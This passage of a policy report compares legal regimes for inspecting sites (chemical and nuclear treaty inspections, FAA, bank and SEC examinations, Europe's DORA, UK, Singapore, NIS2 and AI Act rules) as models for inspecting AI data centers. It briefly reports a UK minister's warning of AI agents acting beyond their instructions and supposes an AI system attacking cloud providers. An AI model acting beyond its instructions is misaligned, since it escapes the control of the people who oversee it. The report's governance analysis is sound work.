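| Challenge | 12 hours before they reach the United States | 84 hours | Criminal |

The government should usually be able to meet these deadlines. If it takes the full six hours to notify a Schedule 2 plant and the company uses all four of its hours before refusing, BIS still has 38 hours to get a warrant before the inspectors arrive. For a Schedule 3 plant, it has 110 hours. The deadline is tightest for a Schedule 1 plant, where BIS has 14 hours before the inspectors land, plus the time they take to travel to the site. Officials can sometimes get a warrant within minutes, as the Kansas kennel case showed.

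The company also gets the warning. Two days is plenty of time to tidy up paperwork, but traces of a banned chemical may be hard to remove.

BIS hosted the first inspection of an American company in May 2000. It had hosted 67 by February 2006 and reached 100 in 2008, a rate of about one a month. American law caps routine inspections of Schedule 3 and similar plants at 20 a year for the whole country, and most plants cannot have more than two a year. The program is small, but it has given BIS, which is also responsible for chip exports, long experience of taking foreign inspectors around private industrial sites.

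BIS (2008) announced that the first 100 inspections had taken place with no reported loss of confidential business information. This is encouraging, but BIS was celebrating its own program, and Carnahan had warned that a company might not discover industrial espionage until long after the inspector had left the country.

### Challenge inspections and the need for evidence

The United States may get only 12 hours' warning of a challenge inspection, but the treaty gives a country up to 108 hours after the inspectors land before it must let them inside the site, according to Hersey and Ventura. The government could therefore have about five days to find a judge.

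The harder problem is evidence, because the treaty's standard for an inspection is much lower than the standard for a criminal warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has violated the act. Under the treaty, the requesting country must explain its concern and provide the information behind it, and the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. A request could easily survive that vote and still not contain enough evidence to show an American judge probable cause, especially if the requesting country did not want to reveal its intelligence sources.

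The Justice Department had wanted a more flexible rule. Under the draft it defended in 1996, an administrative warrant would have been enough for a challenge inspection of a declared plant, and only undeclared sites might have needed a criminal warrant. Carnahan had gone further and argued that administrative warrants could cover every challenge inspection, because a request from a foreign government would be "the ultimate neutral source." This is unconvincing because a neutral plan protects an owner by restricting how anyone can choose the site, whereas a rival government can name a site out of suspicion, hostility or commercial interest.

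Under the rule Congress chose, a declared chemical plant has more protection against a challenge inspection, which happens when another country suspects it of making weapons, than against a routine inspection, which happens when its name comes up on a list. This is odd, but it follows the usual division in American law between administrative and criminal searches. A routine inspector checks a declaration, while a challenge inspector looks for evidence of a particular violation, which may be a crime.

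The act also lets the President refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. This goes further than the treaty, which lets a country protect sensitive areas through managed access, meaning agreed limits on what inspectors see during a visit. If the United States used this power, it would probably invite other countries to refuse inspections too.

Nobody knows how well these rules would work, because no country requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. They still matter for AI because most of the proposed international AI agreements that researchers have compared include challenge inspections. If Congress applied the same rules to those inspections, inspectors acting on another country's suspicion could enter an American data center only with the owner's consent or enough evidence for a criminal warrant.

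Waiting for the warrant could also do more damage at a data center than at a chemical site. Chemical inspectors can start collecting data around a site's perimeter and at its exits within 12 hours of arriving, so a company would have trouble trucking out a stockpile. But monitoring a data center's exits would not stop anyone from deleting files or sending them elsewhere over a network.

### Nuclear sites at two hours' notice

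The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require nuclear-weapon states to accept these checks, but the United States does so voluntarily. To implement this commitment, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations in 10 CFR Part 75 require private license holders to keep records of nuclear material, report on it and admit IAEA inspectors.

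The Additional Protocol, in force for the United States since 2009, lets the IAEA request complementary access to places that routine inspections do not cover. The protocol excludes activities of direct national security significance and the places and information connected to them. Congress passed the United States Additional Protocol Implementation Act in December 2006, according to the U.S. Code.

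The procedure for nuclear sites resembles the one for chemical plants. The US government has to authorize each visit, notify the owner in writing as soon as possible and ask for consent, which the owner can refuse without giving a reason. The government can then apply for an administrative warrant without the owner taking part. Under the U.S. Code, it must either present specific evidence that information reported about a site is wrong or incomplete, or show that the choice of site followed a reasonable general plan with neutral criteria. Unlike a chemical challenge inspection, a visit based on suspicion does not need a criminal warrant.

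The neutral plan may be difficult to use here. The Additional Protocol bars the IAEA from checking countries' declarations "mechanistically or systematically" and provides for selective access to many places. This helps the IAEA follow up anything odd and keeps visits unpredictable, but judges expect an administrative plan to be systematic. The government would probably have to persuade the IAEA to explain how it chose the site, or rely instead on evidence about that site.

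The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice of complementary access. But if its inspectors are already on a nuclear site for another visit, they can ask to see any other place on that site with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. A judge could perhaps issue a warrant that fast if the government had prepared most of the application in advance. But within the same notice period, the government would also have to notify the owner, wait for an answer and describe the areas it wanted to search.

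Congress let officials enter at short notice without consent or a warrant, "to the extent such access is consistent with the Fourth Amendment." The clause provides statutory authority but leaves the constitutional question to the courts. The government would have a good argument that such entry is constitutional at most nuclear plants, because the industry is almost certainly closely regulated and the owner already has inspectors on the site. The argument would be weaker for a building on the same site that belonged to an unrelated business.

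An owner who refuses access has to guess how a court would rule. Willfully refusing authorized access carries a civil penalty of up to $25,000 per day, and the owner can get a hearing before paying, but only after refusing. The right to review before any penalty, which the Supreme Court recognized in *Patel*, does not extend to closely regulated industries.

Congress could put the same clause in a law on data centers. This would make clear that inspectors had statutory authority to enter within two hours. They would still need a warrant unless the owner consented, there was an emergency, or the courts accepted that data centers are closely regulated too.

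## Aviation and financial inspections

Federal inspectors can board an airliner or examine a bank's records without a warrant. They rarely have to force entry, because a company that refuses them may lose the certificate, charter or registration it needs to do business. Bank regulators can also examine the technology companies that handle a bank's data. Federal Reserve examiners used this authority to visit an Amazon facility in Virginia in 2019.

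### Airline inspections at any time or place

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies pilots, aircraft, and the companies that build, fly and repair aircraft. It can also check them after it issues a certificate. Under section 44709 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, the FAA "may reinspect at any time" a civil aircraft, an engine, a propeller, an aircraft manufacturer or an air agency, a category that includes repair stations and flight schools. The section does not require the FAA to suspect a defect first.

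Airlines and charter companies must also allow the FAA to inspect or test them "at any time or place" under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Conducting tests and inspections* (2024). The FAA checks whether they are complying with aviation law, their certificate and their operations specifications, which set out the kinds of flying it has approved. Each company must also keep a current list at its main base showing where each required record is and who is responsible for it, so an inspector who arrives unannounced knows whom to ask. A data center law could copy the list requirement, because three companies probably hold the logs at a site like the Abilene campus.

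In the Code of Federal Regulations, *Inspections and tests* requires commuter and charter companies and their employees to allow inspections, including during a flight. On larger airlines, the captain must give an inspector who shows the right credential "free and uninterrupted access" to the cockpit. The inspector can watch the crew work instead of reconstructing the flight from records. The closest equivalent in a data center would be watching a job while it runs, which is technically much harder.

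### Suspension instead of forced entry

The FAA can suspend an airline's certificate if the airline refuses to produce it or a required record. The FAA can also suspend or revoke a certificate after a reinspection or other investigation if it decides that safety and the public interest require it. When an inspector finds that an aircraft is unsafe, the airline may not use it for five days unless the FAA is satisfied that it is safe again.

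A certificate holder can normally answer the charges first. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 49, §44709*, it can then appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency, and the appeal usually pauses the FAA's order. In an emergency, however, the order takes effect at once. The company then has 48 hours to ask the Board to review the FAA's claim of an emergency, and the Board has five days to rule on that request. The Board must decide the appeal itself within 60 days. An airline that used its full 48 hours could therefore be grounded for a week before anyone outside the FAA ruled on the emergency claim.

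Few airlines would let their aircraft be grounded to keep an inspector out of a hangar. The FAA also has little reason to force entry, because even a defective aircraft can't crash while it is grounded.

Suspension would work less well for data centers. It could stop a training run, but it wouldn't reveal what the chips had computed last month or prevent someone from copying a finished model. Shutting down a shared site would also hurt tenants who had done nothing wrong, and a regulator might hesitate if those tenants included hospitals. A narrower penalty would be more credible, such as suspending one tenant's large training runs or barring it from installing more chips.

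The government can punish a company for refusing a warrantless inspection only if the inspection is constitutional. Courts would very likely uphold the FAA's inspections, because the federal government has regulated aviation in detail since 1926 and unsafe aircraft kill people. The FAA therefore doesn't need the weaker argument that airlines consent to inspection by accepting a certificate. The phrase "at any time or place" is the most vulnerable part of its rule, because it does little to limit an inspector's discretion and, unlike the mine safety law in *Dewey*, sets no minimum number of visits.

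### How bank examination works

Federal law has authorized examiners to inspect national banks since the 1860s. Today the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters those banks, can make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers under oath. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, examines state-chartered banks that are its members. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation examines most other banks.

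Lawyers call the government's power to examine banks a visitorial power, from the old idea that a government that creates a corporation may visit it to check its conduct. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court described this power as perhaps the most effective weapon in federal bank regulation. Lower courts have treated banking as closely regulated, and it has been supervised for much longer than the junkyards in *Burger*.

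Federal law generally requires a full on-site examination of each insured bank at least once every 12 months. Smaller banks in good condition can wait 18 months, and in 2018 Congress extended that option to qualifying banks with less than $3 billion in assets. State examiners can conduct some of these examinations instead of federal examiners. The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond's *Supervision & Credit* describes a risk-based approach, in which the amount of work depends on a bank's size and complexity.

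Examiners usually announce a visit and request documents in advance. They then review samples of loans, test the bank's controls, interview managers and rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5. A bank may be able to tidy its files before the visit, but it can't easily fix its bad loans. Examiners can also compare its records with those of borrowers and other banks.

Each of the largest banks has a dedicated team of examiners that works all year, reading the bank's internal reports and carrying out a series of narrow reviews. The OCC has traditionally placed some of these examiners in offices inside the bank, much as the NRC places resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Examiners on site learn how a complicated business works, but they may also become too sympathetic to it. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision before the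 financial crisis. He found that its staff had been too deferential to the banks. Inspectors stationed permanently at a data center would face the same risk.

A bank that resists examination may face fines or an order to comply, and in serious cases it may lose its deposit insurance. Anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination can go to prison for up to five years. Because of these penalties, bank examiners, like the FAA, have little need to enter by force.

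A bank's examination report and rating are confidential. They belong to the regulator, and the bank generally can't publish them without permission. The Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records, exempts them. A bank that gives an examiner a legally privileged document can still assert the privilege against everyone else. These rules encourage banks to be frank with examiners, but they make it hard for the public to judge how well the examiners do their work.

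### Securities examinations

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examines brokers, who trade securities for customers, and investment advisers, who manage or advise on other people's money. By statute, their records are subject "at any time, or from time to time" to reasonable examination. SEC examiners often work in a firm's offices, but the statutes cover access to records, whereas the FAA can also test equipment.

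In recent years the SEC has examined roughly 10 to 15 percent of registered advisers a year, chosen largely by risk, rather than following an annual cycle like the one for banks. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which the brokerage industry funds and the SEC oversees, conducts many of the examinations of brokers. SEC staff usually send a document request before a visit but can arrive unannounced. They normally describe any problems in a private letter and can refer serious ones to the SEC's enforcement lawyers. The SEC can suspend or revoke the registration of a firm that withholds required records.

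Brokers often store records with other companies, which must normally promise the SEC in writing to let examiners inspect the records. Because a cloud company may be unable to read a customer's encrypted files, the SEC added an alternative in 2022 for electronic records that the broker can reach without the cloud company's help. Under this alternative, the cloud company promises not to obstruct officials who want to examine or download those records. The SEC can then get the broker's data without anyone entering the server floor, but that access would not help an inspector count chips.

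### The Bank Service Company Act

The closest American precedent for inspecting a data center is the Bank Service Company Act of 1962. When a bank hires another company to perform certain services, the bank's regulator may examine that work "to the same extent as if" the bank were doing it on its own premises. The bank must tell its regulator about the arrangement within 30 days.

A bank's supplier doesn't need a license and may never have dealt with a bank regulator, but it becomes subject to examination because of the work it does for the bank. Congress could use the same approach for AI by letting a regulator that oversees an AI developer also examine the data centers where the developer trains its models.

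The Act covers check sorting, the posting of deposits, and "clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical, or similar functions." It isn't obvious that this includes cloud computing. According to Perkins Coie's *The Federal Reserve Is Considering Oversight of Data Storage TSPs*, a Federal Reserve lawyer thought the Act let the Fed examine suppliers even if they were technology companies rather than banks. The trade publication Banking Dive reported that cloud companies have argued that they only sell the system, and that customers are responsible for running and securing it.

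The Fed has the better argument when a cloud company manages the database that holds a bank's accounts, since that is close to bookkeeping. Its argument is weaker when a data center operator only rents a bank space and electricity, which is more like providing an office.

The Act is also weak on enforcement. Its strongest penalties apply to service companies that banks own. Regulators can put pressure on an independent supplier mainly through its customers, by telling a bank to stop using a supplier that won't cooperate. A cloud company could also object under the Fourth Amendment that accepting a bank as a customer doesn't place it in a closely regulated industry. Regulators can reduce that risk by having banks write examination rights into their contracts, so that the supplier has agreed to them.

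### What the Federal Reserve saw at Amazon

In April 2019 examiners from the Richmond Fed visited an Amazon facility in Virginia. The Wall Street Journal revealed the visit that August, citing people familiar with it, and most of what the public knows comes from its account. The examiners focused on resilience and backup systems, to assess whether banks' data and services would survive a failure at Amazon. They described the visit as the first in their ongoing oversight of the company, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Regulators Inspected Amazon Cloud Unit When Capital One Breach Was Underway* (2019).

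An Amazon employee escorted the Fed's examiners, who could read certain documents on Amazon's laptops but could not take anything away, according to the news site PYMNTS. When the examiners later asked for more documents, Amazon wanted to know how the Fed would store and use its data, who would have access to it, and for how long.

The article *Fed hiring more staff to examine cloud providers*, in the trade publication Risk.net, describes a visit by bank examiners to the "offices" of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and calls it the first formal examination of a cloud provider. The visit shows that a cloud company will admit bank examiners. But the examiners may not have seen any servers, so it is poor evidence that they can walk through a data hall, open racks or copy logs.

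Around the time of the visit, a former Amazon employee broke into data that the bank Capital One kept in Amazon's cloud. American Banker's *Fed's examination of the cloud; lawmakers seek meeting with CapOne, Amazon* reports that the same examiners regulated Capital One and apparently didn't know about the theft. It would be unfair to blame them, because Capital One itself found out only in July, after an outsider tipped it off. The intruder had exploited a badly configured firewall on Capital One's side. That supports the cloud companies' argument about who is responsible for security, but it suggests that inspectors who examine only the operator will miss problems in a tenant's systems.

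Representatives Katie Porter and Nydia Velázquez wrote to the Treasury Secretary in August 2019 to ask for stronger supervision of the largest cloud companies. According to the trade publication CFO Dive, their letter described the Fed's powers under the Bank Service Company Act as limited and noted that an Amazon employee had chaperoned the examiners. But escorts are normal even at nuclear and chemical sites. The more serious limits were that Amazon chose what went on the laptops and that the examiners left without copies. An examiner who can't take copies has to rely on notes and will struggle to prove later that a document has changed.

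Amazon's questions about its data were reasonable. Bank examination rules keep findings confidential, but the Act doesn't specify how examiners should copy or store a cloud company's technical records. A statute on data centers could set these procedures so that inspectors don't have to negotiate them after they arrive.

### Europe's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The European Union's equivalent is much more detailed. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets three EU authorities (one for banking, one for insurance and pensions, and one for securities markets) oversee technology suppliers that the financial sector depends on. Each year they designate suppliers as critical based on how many financial firms use them, what for, and how easily those firms could switch.

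The authorities published the first list on November 18, 2025, according to *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) from ESMA, the markets authority. The law firm PwC Legal reported that the 19 companies include AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and IBM, as well as Equinix and InterXion, which rent out data center space. Oracle, the tenant at Abilene, is on the list through a Dutch subsidiary. DORA can therefore reach both a building's operator and a tenant who runs machines there.

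For each critical supplier, one of the three authorities acts as Lead Overseer. It works with a joint examination team made up of its own staff and staff from national regulators. The team assesses the supplier's risks each year and plans inspections based on them, but it can add an inspection if a new risk appears.

The European Union's *Article 39 Inspections* (2022) lets inspectors enter "any business premises, land or property" of a supplier and seal premises or records for as long as the inspection requires. Inspectors must carry written authorization, and the Lead Overseer must issue a formal decision that gives the inspection's purpose and start date, the penalties for refusing, and the supplier's right to go to the EU's Court of Justice.

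The Lead Overseer must give reasonable notice unless there is an emergency or a warning would make the inspection ineffective. The regulator, rather than a judge, orders the inspection, although European human rights law limits entry to business premises too.

DORA lets inspectors examine all the systems, networks, devices and data that help provide services to financial firms. In a shared cloud, this could include equipment that other customers also use. But the oversight doesn't extend to a supplier's dealings with customers outside finance, so inspectors couldn't use DORA to check a training run just because the developer rented chips from AWS.

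After the visit, the team sends the supplier a report to fact-check. The Lead Overseer then has three months from the end of the inspection to issue recommendations. The supplier has 60 days to accept them or explain why it won't. If the explanation is inadequate, the authorities publicly name the supplier, and as a last resort national regulators can make financial firms stop using it. The European Supervisory Authorities' *Guide on oversight activities* (2025) sets out this process.

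### Refusing a DORA inspection

Article 39 doesn't authorize inspectors to force their way in. A supplier that refuses entry can face a daily fine of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide revenue, for at most six months. The maximum total is therefore about half a percent of a year's revenue, or roughly $500 million for a company with $100 billion in sales. But the fine can't begin for at least 30 days after the supplier receives notice of the inspection decision. That is enough time to alter logs, so the fine does little to protect a surprise inspection.

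National regulators can also require financial firms to end their contracts with a supplier that refuses. That would hurt the supplier more, but the authorities designate a supplier as critical partly because its customers can't easily replace it. Forcing banks to leave AWS in a hurry might cause the disruption that DORA is meant to prevent. The FAA's threat to ground an airline is more credible because passengers can usually fly with a competitor.

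DORA is weaker still outside the EU. Overseers can inspect a foreign site only if they can't do their job adequately from within the EU and the site is directly connected to services for EU financial firms. The supplier must also consent, and the foreign country's authority must not object. Oracle could therefore refuse an inspection at Abilene. If an inspection can't go ahead, the overseers have to work from the documents they have. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, reported doubts about how much control this gives regulators over American cloud companies.

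### DORA inspections by late 2026

The European Supervisory Authorities planned their first examinations for 2026, according to their *Programma di lavoro ESAs 2026* (2025). PwC Legal's *Joint Committee of the ESAs Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports that they had set up the joint examination teams by the end of 2025 and drafted oversight plans for 2026.

It isn't clear whether any team has yet inspected a data center. The European Banking Authority's public page, *DORA oversight*, lists no inspections. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) also mentions none in its account of a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026, where officials discussed how DORA was working. This is weak evidence that no inspection has happened, because the authorities don't publish their recommendations to suppliers and have no obvious reason to announce a visit.

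At the same conference, officials said that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria for critical suppliers in future. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, and the authorities have set no date for adding such companies. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining. A company can already pay €50,000 to apply for designation. If OpenAI were on the list, overseers could inspect its premises and systems as well as those of its cloud suppliers, but only for risks to financial firms.

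### The powers compared

| Power | Legal basis | Notice | Scope | Main sanction for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA inspection | 49 U.S.C. 44709 and 14 CFR 119.59 | None required | Aircraft, operations and records | Suspension or loss of the certificate, at once in an emergency |
| Bank examination | Federal banking statutes, including 12 U.S.C. 481 and 1820 | Usually given | All the affairs of the bank | Orders, fines or loss of deposit insurance; prison for corrupt obstruction |
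| SEC examination | Securities Exchange Act, section 17; Investment Advisers Act, section 204 | Usually given, but surprise visits are allowed | Records of brokers and advisers | Suspension or loss of registration |
| Examination of a bank's supplier | Bank Service Company Act, 12 U.S.C. 1867(c) | Not specified in the Act | Services the supplier performs for the bank | Mainly the loss of bank customers |
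| DORA inspection | DORA, Article 39 | Reasonable notice, except in an emergency or where it would defeat the inspection | Premises, systems and data used to serve financial firms | Daily fines after at least 30 days; possible loss of financial customers |

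## Data center inspection laws in Britain, the European Union, Singapore and China

Officials in the European Union and China can already inspect data centers, and Britain and Singapore are setting up similar powers. These powers are mainly meant to keep data centers online, keep hackers out and reduce energy use, not to supervise AI training, and those purposes limit what inspectors may look for. The table covers routine inspections and leaves out criminal investigations.

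| Place | Data centers covered | Does routine entry need a judge's approval? | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (bill not yet law) | 1 MW or more, or 10 MW if only the owner uses it | No | Security and resilience |
| European Union | Mostly medium and large companies that sell data center services | Depends on national law | Cybersecurity |
| Singapore | 3 MW or more | Yes, unless the occupier consents | Security, resilience and energy |
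| China | Any company that provides internet data center services | No | Network security and help for the police |

### Entry at any reasonable time in Britain

Britain regulates the cybersecurity of essential services, such as power and water, under *The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018*. Regulation 16 lets regulators inspect the companies that run these services. It also lets the Information Commissioner, the national data protection regulator, inspect online marketplaces, search engines and cloud companies.

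An inspector may enter a company's premises "at any reasonable time," except for private homes, with reasonable grounds to believe that entry "may be necessary or helpful" for the inspection. That is a very low bar. The inspector doesn't need a warrant or any suspicion that the company has broken the rules, and the regulation doesn't require advance notice. Once inside, the inspector can:

- examine, copy or remove documents, and examine or remove equipment;
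- demand relevant material immediately or by a deadline;
- take statements from anyone;
- test the company's systems, or tell the company to test them;
- take any other action that is appropriate and reasonably required.

The regulation doesn't mention force. A company that keeps an inspector out breaks its duty to cooperate, and the regulator can order it to comply and then fine it.

An inspector can also order a company not to alter relevant information or make it inaccessible, even if the company holds it elsewhere. If staff in another city then change a server log before a hearing, the change is a breach of the regulations, which may be easier to prove than whatever the log showed.

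Removing equipment is the most drastic of these powers, since one server may hold many customers' data. Before removing anything or demanding that the company preserve it, the inspector must take proportionate steps to ensure the company can still meet its duties under the regulations. The inspector may also consult people about the risks. The inspector must keep anything removed secure and, where practicable, give the company a notice identifying it. The regulations set no fixed deadline for returning it. These safeguards protect the essential service fairly well, but they don't cover how the inspector should handle customers' data.

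The regulator can send its own staff, appoint someone else, or direct the company to appoint an inspector the regulator has approved. It can also make the company pay the reasonable costs. This resembles the accredited auditors that Avellar and Grunewald proposed for chip exports.

The British regulations define an inspection to include both checking compliance and gathering evidence of a suspected failure. American law would treat evidence gathering more strictly if the failure were a crime. The British regulations punish failures with civil fines, so the distinction between the two purposes matters less.

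Regulation 16 allows inspectors to run tests only to check claims about the security of a network or information system. An inspector could test whether outsiders can break into the servers that hold an AI model, but not whether the model would help someone build a weapon.

### The British bill on data centers

The UK government's *Data centres*, a policy paper updated in March 2026, explains why ministers want to extend these rules. The government designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in 2024, but they still have no minimum cybersecurity or resilience requirements. In July 2022, two data centers serving a National Health Service trust failed in a heatwave. The failures took down most clinical computer systems at three hospitals and cost the trust £1.4 million in unplanned technology spending.

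The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make data centers an essential service and have Ofcom, the communications regulator, oversee them. It would generally cover any data center that supplies at least 1 megawatt to its installed computing equipment in normal operation, a measure called rated IT load. The threshold would be 10 megawatts for an enterprise data center, which serves only the company that owns it. At the Abilene campus's rate of about 2 kilowatts per chip, 1 megawatt would supply roughly 500 AI chips and 10 megawatts about 5,000. The bill would therefore cover any building large enough to train a leading AI model, even if the developer owned it and had no customers there.

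Operators would have to register with Ofcom within three months of being designated and report serious incidents. Ofcom could demand information, interview staff, enter premises to examine infrastructure, and impose daily fines for continuing breaches. The rules would also apply to government data centers, but not to services that the intelligence agencies provide or that handle secret or top secret data for the government.

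The bill is not yet law. The House of Commons considered the House of Lords' amendments on November 24, 2026, and the Lords were due to consider the bill again on December 7, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). After the bill becomes law, ministers will still have to make regulations to bring the data center rules into force. Until then, officials can inspect a cloud company under regulation 16 but not a company that only rents out the building.

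If the Abilene campus were in Britain, Ofcom would eventually supervise Crusoe as the building's operator, and the Information Commissioner could inspect Oracle as a cloud company. OpenAI would be harder to inspect, because developing AI is not in itself an essential service. Ministers began to address that gap in October 2026, when the minister for AI warned Parliament of serious incidents in which AI agents act beyond their instructions (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He said the government would consider how the bill could better protect essential services from emerging threats.

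The government tabled an amendment a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to investigate how cybersecurity incidents involving AI occur and prevent them from recurring. Regulations and a consultation with industry would follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets the amendment much more broadly. On her reading, the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and make developers test their models. If an energy company or data center used an AI model, the bill could cover the model's developer as a critical supplier. She also objects that ministers introduced the clause so late that Parliament had little chance to examine it.

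Smith was arguing against the clause and described its widest possible use, but her concern is reasonable because ministers plan to settle much of the detail in later regulations. Even on her reading, the power applies only if an essential service uses the model. A new model still in training has no users, so the power would not cover it at the stage when many AI verification proposals would have inspectors visit.

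### Singapore's two licenses

Singapore's parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill in October 2026. It requires licenses from the Info-communications Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecommunications and media.

One license is for operating a data center. As introduced in September, the Parliament of Singapore's *Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026) defines a data center as a facility with a critical IT load of at least 3 megawatts. Critical IT load is the maximum power the facility is designed to supply to its computing and network equipment, so an operator can't avoid the license by leaving racks empty. License holders must meet environmental requirements, report regularly and disclose changes of ownership.

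The other license is for major foundational digital infrastructure services, whose failure would probably disrupt many businesses. Providers must protect these services against attack, plan for interruptions and report incidents. A foreign company that serves users in Singapore may need this license even if its computers are elsewhere. About two-thirds of Singapore's 70 data centers will need it, according to *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026). IMDA can fine companies up to S$1 million or 10 percent of their turnover in Singapore.

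A company that trained AI models for its own use in a large Singapore data center would need the operator's license. It might not need the infrastructure license, because the bill's definition of a data center service excludes a facility that only its operator uses, unless the operator sells cloud computing from it. IMDA would then check the company's environmental performance more than its security. Reliable electricity figures would still help anyone trying to estimate how many chips a building contains.

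The operator's license doesn't apply to government data centers in government buildings or to university data centers dedicated to research and development, so a large academic AI cluster could be exempt.

### Routine entry and investigations in Singapore

The bill gives IMDA different powers for checking compliance and for investigating offenses. For routine checks, section 47 lets an authorized officer demand documents and information from a license holder. The license holder can refuse on grounds of legal privilege, but not because of a confidentiality clause in a contract. A company that discloses a customer's information carefully and in good faith to comply with the demand doesn't break the contract.

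Section 48 lets officers make routine visits to premises that a license holder occupies to check that it is following the rules or has given IMDA correct information. They can take measurements, photograph the premises, copy records, question people and operate electronic equipment, including to transfer data to a storage device they have brought.

However, they can enter only if the occupier consents or a Magistrate's Court issues a warrant. Any search or seizure requires a warrant, even if the occupier has consented to entry. The bill doesn't define where an inspection ends and a search begins. Reading serial numbers on an open rack is presumably an inspection, while opening a locked cabinet against the company's wishes looks more like a search.

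This is close to the compromise in *Camara*, the San Francisco housing case, because the magistrate doesn't need evidence of a violation and only has to find that entry, search or seizure is necessary for one of the purposes in section 48. An American judge would also ask whether the agency had chosen the site under a neutral plan. The Singapore bill doesn't require such a plan, so it gives a company less protection against officials who single it out. But a magistrate who reads "necessary" strictly might ask why a written demand would not be enough.

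If IMDA suspects an offense, section 49 lets its investigation officers demand documents, order witnesses to attend and question them, although witnesses don't have to incriminate themselves. To enter premises under section 50, an officer must persuade a magistrate that there are reasonable grounds to suspect they contain relevant documents, or a computer that holds them. The magistrate must also have reason to suspect that someone has failed to hand the documents over, or would hide or destroy them if asked.

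A section 50 warrant can authorize reasonable force. Officers can search computers, copy what they find, and order people to provide passwords. The warrant lasts a month and can cover any premises, so officers could use it to enter a tenant's office as well as the data center. They must show it to the owner or occupier if one is present, and leave a list of what they take.

| | Routine entry (section 48) | Investigative entry (section 50) |
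|---|---|---|
| Who enters | Authorized officers | Investigation officers |
| Reason | To check compliance or information | To obtain documents about a suspected offense |
| Premises | Those a license holder occupies | Any premises named in the warrant |
| Authority | Consent or a warrant; a warrant for any search or seizure | A warrant based on reasonable suspicion |
| Express power to use force | No | Yes |
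| Express power to demand passwords | No | Yes |

Section 18 of the bill also gives a minister an emergency power to authorize any person, without a magistrate's involvement, to take measures against a serious and imminent threat to national security, the economy or public safety. These can include police powers to access computers and decrypt data. Anyone who obstructs the measures without a reasonable excuse can go to prison for up to 10 years. But the threat has to arise from a danger to the continuous supply of a major infrastructure service. The power might therefore cover an AI system that was attacking Singapore's cloud providers, but it would not cover a training run that the government merely considered reckless, as long as the data center kept working.

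### On-site checks under the NIS2 Directive

Britain's 2018 regulations implemented an EU cybersecurity directive, which the EU has since replaced with a stricter one called NIS2. The sectors NIS2 covers include data center services and cloud computing. Member states had until October 2024 to write it into national law, and many missed the deadline.

Article 32 requires national authorities to be able to carry out "on-site inspections and off-site supervision, including random checks." It applies to essential entities, which in these sectors generally means companies with at least 250 staff, or with turnover above €50 million and a balance sheet above €43 million. Authorities can also order security audits, scan systems for weaknesses, and request data and documents. Under Article 33, they can inspect most medium-sized companies only after receiving evidence or another indication of a breach.

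Random checks serve much the same purpose as the neutral plans that American judges look for. But the directive lets each country decide how to choose companies at random, how much notice to give, and whether inspectors need a warrant or can force a door.

German constitutional law offers one possible answer to these questions. In a 1971 case about a dry-cleaning business, the Federal Constitutional Court held that an ordinary inspection of business premises is not a search that needs a judge's order. A statute must authorize the visit and make its purpose and scope clear, the visit must be necessary for that purpose, and officials must come when the business normally uses the premises. These conditions resemble the ones in *Burger*, the American junkyard case, but they apply even if the business isn't in a closely regulated industry.

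NIS2 has two gaps that matter for AI. Its preamble excludes data centers that a company runs only for its own purposes, so a developer that trained models in its own building might avoid the data center rules. Britain's bill would cover the same building if it were above 10 megawatts. The directive also puts a cloud or data center company under the authority of the member state where it has its main establishment. If that is Ireland, German officials may need Ireland's cooperation to inspect the company's servers in Frankfurt.

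Where the directive applies, inspectors check how a company protects its systems. They might read access logs to see who could reach a model's files, but they have no reason to examine what the model learned. The EU's separate Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to publish figures on their energy use each year, but it doesn't give inspectors access to the buildings.

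### What the AI Act adds

Of the European laws covered here, only the EU's AI Act regulates AI itself. It has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, and for the AI systems that companies build with them.

The European Commission supervises the models through its AI Office and has been able to enforce the rules on them since August 2026. It can demand documents under Article 91. It can evaluate a model under Article 92 if the documents are inadequate or if it needs to investigate risks on a European scale. The developer may have to give the Commission access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither article lets the Commission enter a data center.

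National authorities have wider powers over AI systems because the Act applies the EU's general product safety enforcement rules to them. These rules include powers to inspect sites unannounced and to enter any premises that a company "uses" for its business. A data center where an AI company rents servers could arguably count, even if another company owns the building. National law determines whether officials must apply to a court first.

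The original Act gave the AI Office the same powers when one company develops both the model and the system built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The Commission might therefore be able to enter premises to check ChatGPT as a system, but not to check its underlying model as a model. The Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendments would have made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most such systems and left its exact enforcement powers to later rules.

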